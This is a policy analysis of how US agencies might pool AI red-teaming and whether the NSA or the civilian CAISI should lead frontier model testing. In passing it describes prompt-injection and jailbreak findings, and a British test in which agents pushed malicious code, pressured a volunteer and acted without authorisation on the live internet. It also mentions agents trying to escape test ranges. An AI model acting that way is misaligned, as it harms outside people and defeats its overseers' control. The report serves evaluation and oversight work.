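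A programme manager who suspects that someone has tampered with a chip can ask the center for help, and it finds a member with the right equipment. Members also share licences for tools that scan software for weaknesses. In 2022 an NSA laboratory in the federation published guides on protecting programmable chips, which could also help programmes that never asked the center for help.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the center, now also supervises the CDAO and developmental testing. Adding AI red teams to the center would therefore be fairly simple administratively, and probably wouldn't need a new law, since an AI model is software. The center would need a way to verify the teams' skill, as the NSA does by certifying cyber red teams.

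Under this model, members test a system only when someone asks, so a manager who expects bad news can avoid a test by not requesting one, much as programme offices avoided cyber assessments until about 2014. Members also put their own work first, so a laboratory busy with its own service's missile may not test another service's chatbot for months.

The Army's footnote report would quickly reach the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, two intelligence agencies that might use the same AI model. The Secretary of Defense could order all three organisations to strip footnotes, which makes a federation the strongest of the six institutional models inside the department. But the report would not go beyond the department to the CIA, which is not a member of the federation. The procedures that Directive 505 requires for sharing information between the intelligence community and the Pentagon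 could get it there, provided they work in both directions.

### An interagency task force

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce comes closest to the government-wide community that NSCAI proposed. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members. The institute, now CAISI, chaired it. The CDAO and the NSA represented the Defense Department, and the other members were the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. ODNI and the CIA were not on the list.

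The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the ten laboratories. They include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons, and Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley, which mostly do civilian science. This mix suits the task force's subjects, which range from nuclear and biological dangers to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

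Members of the task force agreed to contribute experts, equipment and other resources. They were to work together on new benchmarks, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory chose two representatives, an applied research psychologist and the head of its work on generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Both already had other responsibilities at the laboratory, so the task force probably got only part of their time.

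The interagency group TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office. Its parent body, now called CAISI, changed its name and much of its purpose but, according to NIST, has kept expanding the group. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

It is much harder to find out what the group has produced. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced, unreleased models. It says that experts from other agencies regularly give feedback on this work through the task force. But it does not state how many of the evaluations involved the task force's members, and the group does not seem to have published a joint risk assessment or the results of a joint red-teaming exercise. Members may have done both in secret. On the public evidence, TRAINS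 has helped CAISI test models, but there is little sign that a small agency can ask it for a red team.

Its position also weakened a month after that update, when Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. The institute had set up TRAINS to carry out that memorandum. Officials can meet without a presidential memorandum, and CAISI is still meant to bring agencies together under the AI Action Plan. But a laboratory director now has a better argument for returning a psychologist to her ordinary work.

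Membership matters a great deal when a body has only the resources its members bring. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Super Intelligence Force Trump announced in October does not include CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, although the force also deals with AI's security risks. Including CISA might not have helped much. According to Horizon, by June the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

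In a task force like TRAINS, news of the flaw the Army found has to pass through several people. The Army was not a founding member in its own right, so the tester tells the CDAO, whose representative raises the flaw at the next meeting. CAISI can take it to the company within hours if the company has signed an agreement, but those agreements support only "voluntary product improvements". The CIA hears about the flaw if it has since joined the task force or if someone from the NSA calls. The report is most likely to stall in the CDAO representative's inbox between meetings. Once the report reaches the task force, the members may all agree that footnotes are dangerous, but none of them can commit an agency to removing them.

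### A lead laboratory

Some tests need knowledge that only a few people may lawfully have. *FMF Research Update Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes workshops held in 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body. Experts said at the start that it was difficult to assess how AI might threaten nuclear security without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The obvious answer is to have one specialist institution test every company's models for the dangers in its field.

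The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it for purposes such as developing weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to last until February 2025. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first time a frontier model had run in a top secret environment.

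Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA also supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test cases. With these test cases, the NNSA could check the classifier without revealing secrets, and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

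In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are possible only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

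In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but a further check, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is modest evidence that it works outside the original test, though Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

How the NNSA shared its knowledge matters more for pooling than the percentages do. Many people can use the list, even though only a few could do the red-teaming. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. By Anthropic's account, the hardest part was getting a secretive agency and a private company to exchange information at all. A biological laboratory could try the same approach for dangerous pathogens.

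The Energy Department's laboratories may get more of this work. Horizon considers them a plausible place for evaluations if CAISI's role shrinks, because they have large scientific staffs, supercomputers and classified facilities. In mid-2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also mentioned that the department could evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

However, a laboratory that depends on a company's cooperation can lose access for reasons unrelated to testing. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, which put the NNSA's partnership in doubt. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes how the administration has pushed the laboratories to work with frontier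 AI companies on science. This could compromise their independence as testers, because a laboratory whose physicists rely on a company's model for their research has a reason not to publish embarrassing results about it.

What happens to a report of the footnote flaw depends on which place the model leaves out. If it is an ordinary bridge, a nuclear laboratory has no reason to take the report. If it is a uranium enrichment plant, the laboratory's experts see the danger at once and add details about what an enemy could hide, which makes the report secret. The CIA has cleared staff and gets a copy fairly easily, but the Army's maintenance office does not, and the tester who found the flaw may no longer be allowed to read about it. The solution is to write a second version containing only instructions, as the NNSA did with Anthropic. Here the instruction would be to strip the footnotes.

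### Outside testers

Agencies can also pool testers by hiring the same ones. In February 2025, Scale AI agreed to do joint research with the institute that became CAISI (now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports their first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the benchmark.

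DualChem consists of 600 questions that could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

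Scale has kept the data private so that developers can't train their models on it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in other subjects to give the government a shared testing capacity. It might well do so, but the first benchmark took 20 months. Scale also has a commercial interest, and Meta, which makes its own AI models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

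CAISI has turned to competitions in which outsiders attack AI agents, because a fixed set of questions can't adapt when a model's defences change. NIST argues that security tests have to keep evolving because attackers do. In tests it describes, DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails or running malware than leading American models were. Competitions and bug bounties, such as those the CDAO has tried, bring in many people cheaply, but they can't easily include classified systems.

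Several proposals try to make outside testing more independent. MITRE's July 2024 memo, which called for independent red-teaming of high-risk systems before the government bought them, set out a schedule for the next administration:

- **First 100 days:** find out which agencies and companies already have red-teaming skills, and tell agencies and contractors what the government will require.
- **First six months:** order agencies to carry out independent red-teaming and share the results as widely as possible within the government.
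- **First year:** open a centre for sharing information on AI flaws, and publish as much as is feasible.

Requiring agencies to test AI before buying it is the strongest part of the plan, because a company that wants a contract has a reason to fix what the testers find. But NSPM-11 does not require this. MITRE also deliberately left funding out of the memo, and without money, agencies could end up paying for the cheapest test that satisfies the rule.

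In October 2026 Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments of frontier models under the June executive order. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and one of MITRE's centres. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for money rather than on AI companies. Another candidate, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mainly for the NSA and could end up checking its sponsor's judgement under Liu's plan.

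The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses funding more directly. It objects that companies either evaluate their own models or choose the firms that do, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put independent examiners inside the companies, modelled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. It would also have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. These levels would give testers' findings legal consequences, but only if Congress agreed.

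Major AI companies have promised access to outside examiners, but access is only part of the problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the examiners' results useful. An examiner who works on site but cannot see a model's training records may learn less than a remote team with the right files.

If a contractor working for the Army finds the footnote flaw, the report belongs to the Army, and a confidentiality clause may stop the contractor from warning anyone else. If a bounty hunter finds it in the public version, the report goes to the company that pays the bounty. The company can start retraining immediately, but neither agency knows to strip footnotes in the meantime. The CIA might first hear of the flaw when the company asks the government to approve the change.

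### A shared test range

The last option is for agencies to share a test site and bring their own testers. The Pentagon already does this for conventional cybersecurity testing at its National Cyber Range, which builds isolated copies of networks for testers to attack. NIST launched a more limited service for AI in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. NSPM-11's roadmap for an AI test range is more ambitious, and PNNL has discussed an integrated testbed for AI in nuclear security.

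The British test of July 2026, in which a model tried to push malicious code into a real software project, shows why isolation matters. Agents in that test took unauthorised actions on the live internet in about 8% of runs, so a tester should expect about four incidents involving other people's systems in 50 such runs. On a sealed range, the same behaviour would have produced a useful finding without affecting those systems.

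But isolation makes tests less realistic. The volunteer whom the model tried to pressure was a real person, and a range would need actors or other AI models to play that part. If the model noticed that the project was fake, it might behave better or worse than it would outside the range. A convincing imitation of the internet, with years of plausible discussions among programmers, would take a lot of work to build. This is probably the best argument for sharing a range, because ten agencies could pool their work on a good copy rather than each build a poor one.

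A shared range also has to keep each user's work separate. The operators would have to erase each team's data before the next team arrived and protect any unreleased model that a company had lent for testing. They would also need to watch for agents trying to escape the range. A fault in the range's defences would put every user at risk.

In the footnote case, the range's staff know that an Army team tested the model, but not what the team found. The CIA never receives the team's report, so when its own testers use the range a month later, they start from scratch.

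The range could prevent this by requiring every team, as a condition of use, to leave behind a working copy of each successful attack that isn't too sensitive to share. The CIA could then run the whole collection against its own model on the range without telling anyone which model it uses. This avoids the secrecy problem that defeats the hub. It would still be up to the CIA to act on the results.

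### How the models compare

Agencies can combine these models. For example, a task force could decide which attacks belong in the range's collection, and a federation could supply the teams that use it. The ratings below are judgements about each model on its own, under the law as of December 2026.

| Model | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Cost | Authority to compel fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
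| Central hub | High, if it has its own budget | Fast for urgent cases; others wait | Moderate; agencies may hide which models they use | High | None over other departments |
| Federation of teams | Low to moderate; testers work for the agencies they test | Fast among members | Good | Moderate | Strong inside the Pentagon, through the Secretary; none outside |
| Task force | Moderate | Slow between meetings | Moderate; members share only what they may | Low | None |
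| Lead laboratory | Moderate; it may also be the company's research partner | Slow at first, then faster | Very good, sometimes too good for findings to get out | Moderate; the facilities already exist | None |
| Outside testers | Depends on who pays them | Days for a bounty, many months for a new benchmark | Weak without clearances | Low for a competition, high for cleared contractors | None, unless agencies must test before they buy |
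| Shared test range | Same as that of the visiting team | Fast once someone has built it | Very good, if the operators keep users apart | High to build, low per test | None |

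## Should an intelligence agency or a civilian agency lead the testing of companies' models?

Neither an intelligence agency nor a civilian one looks able to test companies' models alone. A civilian agency can more easily publish its methods and work with foreign governments, but the NSA knows things about attackers that most civilian testers may not learn. The choice also affects what happens to a flaw after testers find it, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems and might want to use the flaw itself. As of December 2026, the civilian candidate, CAISI, has a small budget and no permanent director. Three proposals in Congress would put a much stronger regulator in its parent department.

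### CAISI in December 2026

CAISI tests companies' models mostly under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that agencies buy.

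CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

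The June 2026 executive order left CAISI little to do. Its parent, NIST, is only consulted on the classified benchmark and the framework for early access. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) lists the officials the NSA must consult before deciding that a model is covered, and NIST is not among them.

CAISI describes its job in much grander terms. NIST's web page for it under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, still calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Trump ended a similar status when he rescinded NSM-25, but the Commerce Department had separately given CAISI the role described on the page. The department can't make the NSA respect that role, so companies may reasonably be unsure which agency to contact.

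CAISI's budget is a more basic problem. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each tester costs $250,000 in salary and overheads, which is only a guess, $10 million would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computers. That would be eight testers for each of about five frontier developers, and the same staff would also have to test the Chinese models.

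CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration fired one director within days of hiring them in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

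Some people think the move could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Both could happen, because an office that relies on the president's staff for its influence has little reason to annoy them.

CAISI now publishes few findings of its own on American models, which are the ones most Americans use. But it still publishes other work, so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing its research seems too broad. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July it published a joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can achieve with a model's help than without it. In October its partner Scale published the DualChem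 benchmark, FedScoop reported.

### The case for the NSA

In June the White House gave the NSA Director the decision on covered models, the strongest statement of the view that a security agency should lead. Kratsios had already named the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the Energy Department as possible hosts for some evaluations in mid-2025, according to Horizon. In May 2026 officials considered having the Pentagon test the safety of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

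The NSA's greatest advantage is probably its secret knowledge of attackers. Suppose it has learned from intercepted messages that a foreign hacking unit can break into a certain power-station controller but loses access whenever the controller restarts. A model that explains how to keep access after a restart would give the unit what it needs. A civilian tester who had never seen the messages might record the model's answer as one routine success among hundreds.

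The NSA could give CAISI a test about restarts without explaining why it matters. The nuclear weapons agency did something similar when it wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could read. This works for many dangers, but some tests have to stay secret. If a question about an obscure controller suddenly appeared in a civilian test, a foreign spy might work out what the NSA had learned.

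The NSA's many cleared staff and secure computers are a weaker argument for letting it lead. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories also have plenty of both, and a civilian lead can use another agency's secure facilities. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. OpenAI, which wants a civilian lead, also counts classified intelligence and secure computing among the advantages that no private company can match.

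The expertise argument for having an intelligence agency lead is strongest for hacking. Horizon calls people who understand both AI and a security field such as hacking "extremely scarce", and the NSA already employs many expert hackers. If the country has too few testers for two organisations, it might make sense to put them at the NSA. However, an NSA job usually requires American citizenship and a long background check, which rules out many of the people who know most about language models. The NSA's hackers also can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

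SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) collects reactions from the security industry. Robert Costello of Merlin Group thought reviewing models before release would let the government find problems before they did damage. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell doubted that any agency had enough skilled staff to keep up. He suggested copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. AI companies would contribute money and experts, with the government providing the authority. That would ease the shortage of testers, but the companies would be paying the people who judged them.

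### The case for a civilian agency

OpenAI has made the most prominent argument for a civilian lead. In June 2026, the same week as the executive order, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the White House's decision to put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks. A later OpenAI paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment.

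Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, supports a civilian lead for a different reason. thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes him as saying that mostly unclassified testing by CAISI would keep the process from turning into a licensing regime. A company can challenge a public test much more easily than a secret one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex", Lennett reports.

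In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal line by line. The proposal would require companies to have CAISI evaluate their models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop its test methods with the companies whose models it tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, which here would be the companies, including OpenAI.

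OpenAI could still be right about which kind of agency should lead testing. Anthropic took a different position on the government's power eight days later, proposing a system modelled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The choice of who tests models is separate from the choice of who can stop a release. A civilian agency could have the power to stop one, as the Federal Aviation Administration does in aviation, and an intelligence agency could lack it, as the NSA does under the June order.

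Companies might hand over unreleased models more readily to a measurement agency than to an intelligence agency. A company could lose European customers if they believed the NSA had handled its model. But the evidence that companies would refuse to work with the NSA is weak. Large developers commented on the framework and showed models to the government, and the NSA already uses a version of Anthropic's Mythos. These companies have a lot to lose by refusing, however, so their cooperation doesn't prove trust.

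**Foreign partners.** CAISI is the natural counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, and the two have tested models together. The NSA also has close foreign partners, above all Britain's GCHQ and the signals agencies of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It would be an awkward partner, though, for Japan, Kenya or the European Union, which belong to the civilian institutes' network but not to that alliance. Axios noted in August that allies outside the framework were unsure how the United States would carry it out.

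**Publishable methods.** A published test helps people who never deal with the tester. A hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, and a university can repeat it and look for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith" alone. The NSA publishes security guidance, but the president ordered its benchmark classified.

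The case for a civilian lead has weakened most in 2026 on independence. The Trump administration fired a CAISI director within days, and Trump had fired the NSA's director in April 2025. Neither agency is well protected from the White House, and moving the lead from one to the other would do little to change that unless Congress gave the lead agency's director a fixed term or required publication.

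### Flaws that the government might want to keep

Suppose an NSA tester finds that a sentence hidden in an email makes a popular model forward the user's files to a stranger. Supply clerks at an air base use this model, and so does a hostile country's foreign ministry. If the NSA tells the company, the base and the ministry both become safer. If it keeps quiet, it might be able to read the ministry's files, but anyone else who finds the trick can read the base's.

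This worry has some support from inside the government. In a May 2026 news report, reposted without attribution in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), an American official said early access was partly meant to let the intelligence agencies "study and exploit" new models before Russia and China knew what the models could do. This is weak evidence, because the official is anonymous and may have meant using the models rather than breaking them.

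The government has faced the same dilemma with ordinary software for years. It decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public reports it to the NSA, which runs the secretariat.
2. The NSA tells the other agencies with a stake, and they say whether they agree with the finder's proposal to disclose the flaw or keep it.
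3. If they disagree, a board of representatives from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Defense, ODNI and the CIA, looks for consensus and votes if it can't reach one.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the software's maker within days. If it keeps the flaw secret, it must look at the decision again each year.

The board weighs the intelligence that the government would lose against how widely people use the product and how much harm an attacker could do. The Commerce Department already has a vote, although the NSA handles the paperwork.

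The process can go badly wrong. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool. Criminals then used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The government does disclose many flaws. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that it had disclosed 39 in 2023, but it didn't reveal how many it had kept, so outsiders can't calculate the share it discloses.

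The charter does not mention AI, but it applies to commercial and open-source products, so a bug in the code that runs a model should count. A jailbreak is much less certain to count, because the charter excludes cases where someone merely misuses an existing feature to make a device behave unusually. Typing a clever request into a chatbot could easily fit that description. The hidden sentence in the email falls between these two cases, because the user does nothing odd and an outsider steals the files.

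Under the charter, agreements with private partners can also limit disclosure. In August Axios reported that the early-access framework was expected to include nondisclosure requirements. These would probably protect a company's secrets and still let a tester tell the company about a flaw in its own model, but they might keep the tester from warning another company whose model has the same flaw.

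An intelligence agency may be less tempted to keep flaws in AI models secret than it was with Windows, because a company can replace its model every few months and an attack that works on one version may fail on the next. The agency would get more from flaws in open-weight models, since many people keep running old copies. In both cases, a short written rule would help more than a guess about the NSA's motives. The president could order that any flaw found during voluntary testing be reported to the developer by default, and that only the review board can make an exception. CAISI could then truthfully tell companies that giving the government access to a model would not give intelligence agencies a ready supply of attacks.

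### What secrecy has cost

Civilian agencies also withhold findings. In October 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in which a few dozen AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including by spreading misinformation and leaking personal data, but NIST did not publish the report on the exercise. Anonymous sources told WIRED that officials had held back this and several other AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration (Knight, *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, 2025).

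The researchers had used a NIST guide to AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to apply in practice. Losing that finding probably mattered more than losing the count of 139, because companies and agencies that used the same guide could have learned which parts to avoid. None of this required classification, and the exercise seems to have had no secrets to protect. Putting the testers in a civilian agency removes classification as a reason to withhold results, but officials could still withhold them for political reasons.

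A public dispute over the secrecy of frontier testing began in August 2026, after officials showed the early-access framework to companies but declined to publish it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on secret safety measures and on lawmakers who attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. That month, members of Congress also began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, described further questions in October.

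The complaints come from both parties. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He also praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise and asked that the two agencies work together.

Defenders of the secrecy can cite Cairncross's point that fixed rules soon go out of date. They can also argue that the framework is too unfinished to publish. Reed, a columnist at Semafor, notes that no one would accept secret safety tests for drugs or cars, but concludes that the government is not hiding much because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compares the present to the early days of aviation.

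Neither argument supports keeping the procedure secret for long. The government can publish a draft and change it, as NIST does routinely. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy may help the largest companies, because they have seen the framework and their smaller competitors haven't. Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

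Deciding whether to publish test results is harder than deciding whether to publish rules. Publishing that a model can break into hospital networks would help attackers choose a model, and publishing the exact prompts would let them reuse those prompts. Attackers would learn very little from a report that the model resisted 97% of 3,000 attempts, if the prompts were withheld. The DeepSeek evaluation shows that CAISI can publish useful numbers about dangerous behaviour, although publishing bad results is easier when the company is Chinese and has not lent CAISI a model. An American company might stop lending models if every failure made headlines. CAISI could deal with much of this by giving the company 60 days to fix what it can, then publishing the scores, the model version and the number of attempts.

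### A civilian front door

In a split arrangement, companies would deal with CAISI, and the security agencies would run classified tests in the background. Parts of this already exist. CAISI's web page describes its job as leading "unclassified evaluations", and experts from other agencies can join its tests through the TRAINS task force. Britain's institute works with GCHQ in much the same way.

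If a company submitted a new model, CAISI would measure its general hacking ability and try to get past its safeguards. The NSA would then test the model against threats only the agency knows about, such as the power-station controller, and the Energy Department's laboratories would test its nuclear knowledge. Each would send the company an instruction its engineers were allowed to read, for example to refuse questions about restarting a class of controllers, and CAISI would publish what it could.

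This arrangement keeps most of the advantages of both agencies, but Khan points out that using classified intelligence and expertise in model evaluation requires clearances, data-sharing arrangements and ways for agencies to cooperate that are not available "in usable form". She thinks passing the intelligence on may be harder than collecting it. Somebody also has to settle disagreements. If CAISI considers a model safe enough and the NSA does not, the company needs one answer, and the NSA can't always explain its reasons.

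The June order is a poor start for the split between CAISI and the NSA because it lets the NSA Director alone decide which models are covered. If CAISI were the companies' point of contact but the NSA still made that important decision, CAISI would have little more than an administrative role. The president could fix this without moving any testers by having CAISI handle all contact with companies and receive the NSA's conclusions in writing.

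The Energy Department could also lead the testing. Roll Call (2026) reports that a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the department run compulsory reviews of advanced AI. The department is civilian, but its laboratories can handle nuclear secrets, which makes it a sort of compromise between CAISI and the NSA. It might be the best choice if biology and nuclear weapons turn out to matter more than hacking. But its laboratories have research partnerships with AI companies, which could make them less independent.

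NIST's new AI testbed is for other purposes, so it is not a further alternative. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can make testing compulsory. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that voluntary review was the "legal ceiling" on what the president could do alone. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules, including independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A gate sounds firmer than the evaluation OpenAI proposed in June, which could not stop a release.

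By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the newsletter Transformer published that month, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the June order and OpenAI's blueprint.

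| Proposal | Who leads | Power over release | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order (in force) | NSA Director decides which models are covered | None | Voluntary, with a classified benchmark |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None; a developer may release the model if the deadline passes | Compulsory evaluation before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | New Commerce regulator | Can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
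| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New Commerce regulator | Must approve an advanced model before release | Closest to a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | New Commerce regulator | Can block dangerous models | Government evaluators inside the companies |

All three bills would have a civilian department lead the testing. A Commerce regulator would still need the NSA, because it would know no more than CAISI does about the foreign hacking unit and the power-station controller. A regulator with the power to block a model might get help more easily, since other agencies would have a reason to influence its decisions.

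The bills differ most in what happens when the testers fall behind. Suppose the regulator can finish eight evaluations a year and developers submit twelve models. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the other four are released without a finished evaluation, while under the MONITOR Act they wait, and their makers will press the regulator to approve them quickly. With CAISI's present budget, either law would probably disappoint its supporters.

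The SAFE AI Act could help with models that a company uses only internally, which the June order's 30-day period does not cover. An evaluator working on site at the company could test such a model without waiting for the company to submit it. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may start to adopt their views or hope for a job there. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

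The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model without binding safety standards to judge it against. The regulator could respond to new dangers, but a developer might not know that its model would be blocked until it was. To make such decisions look fair, the regulator would need to publish its test methods and its reasons, which would be far easier in the Commerce Department than at the NSA.
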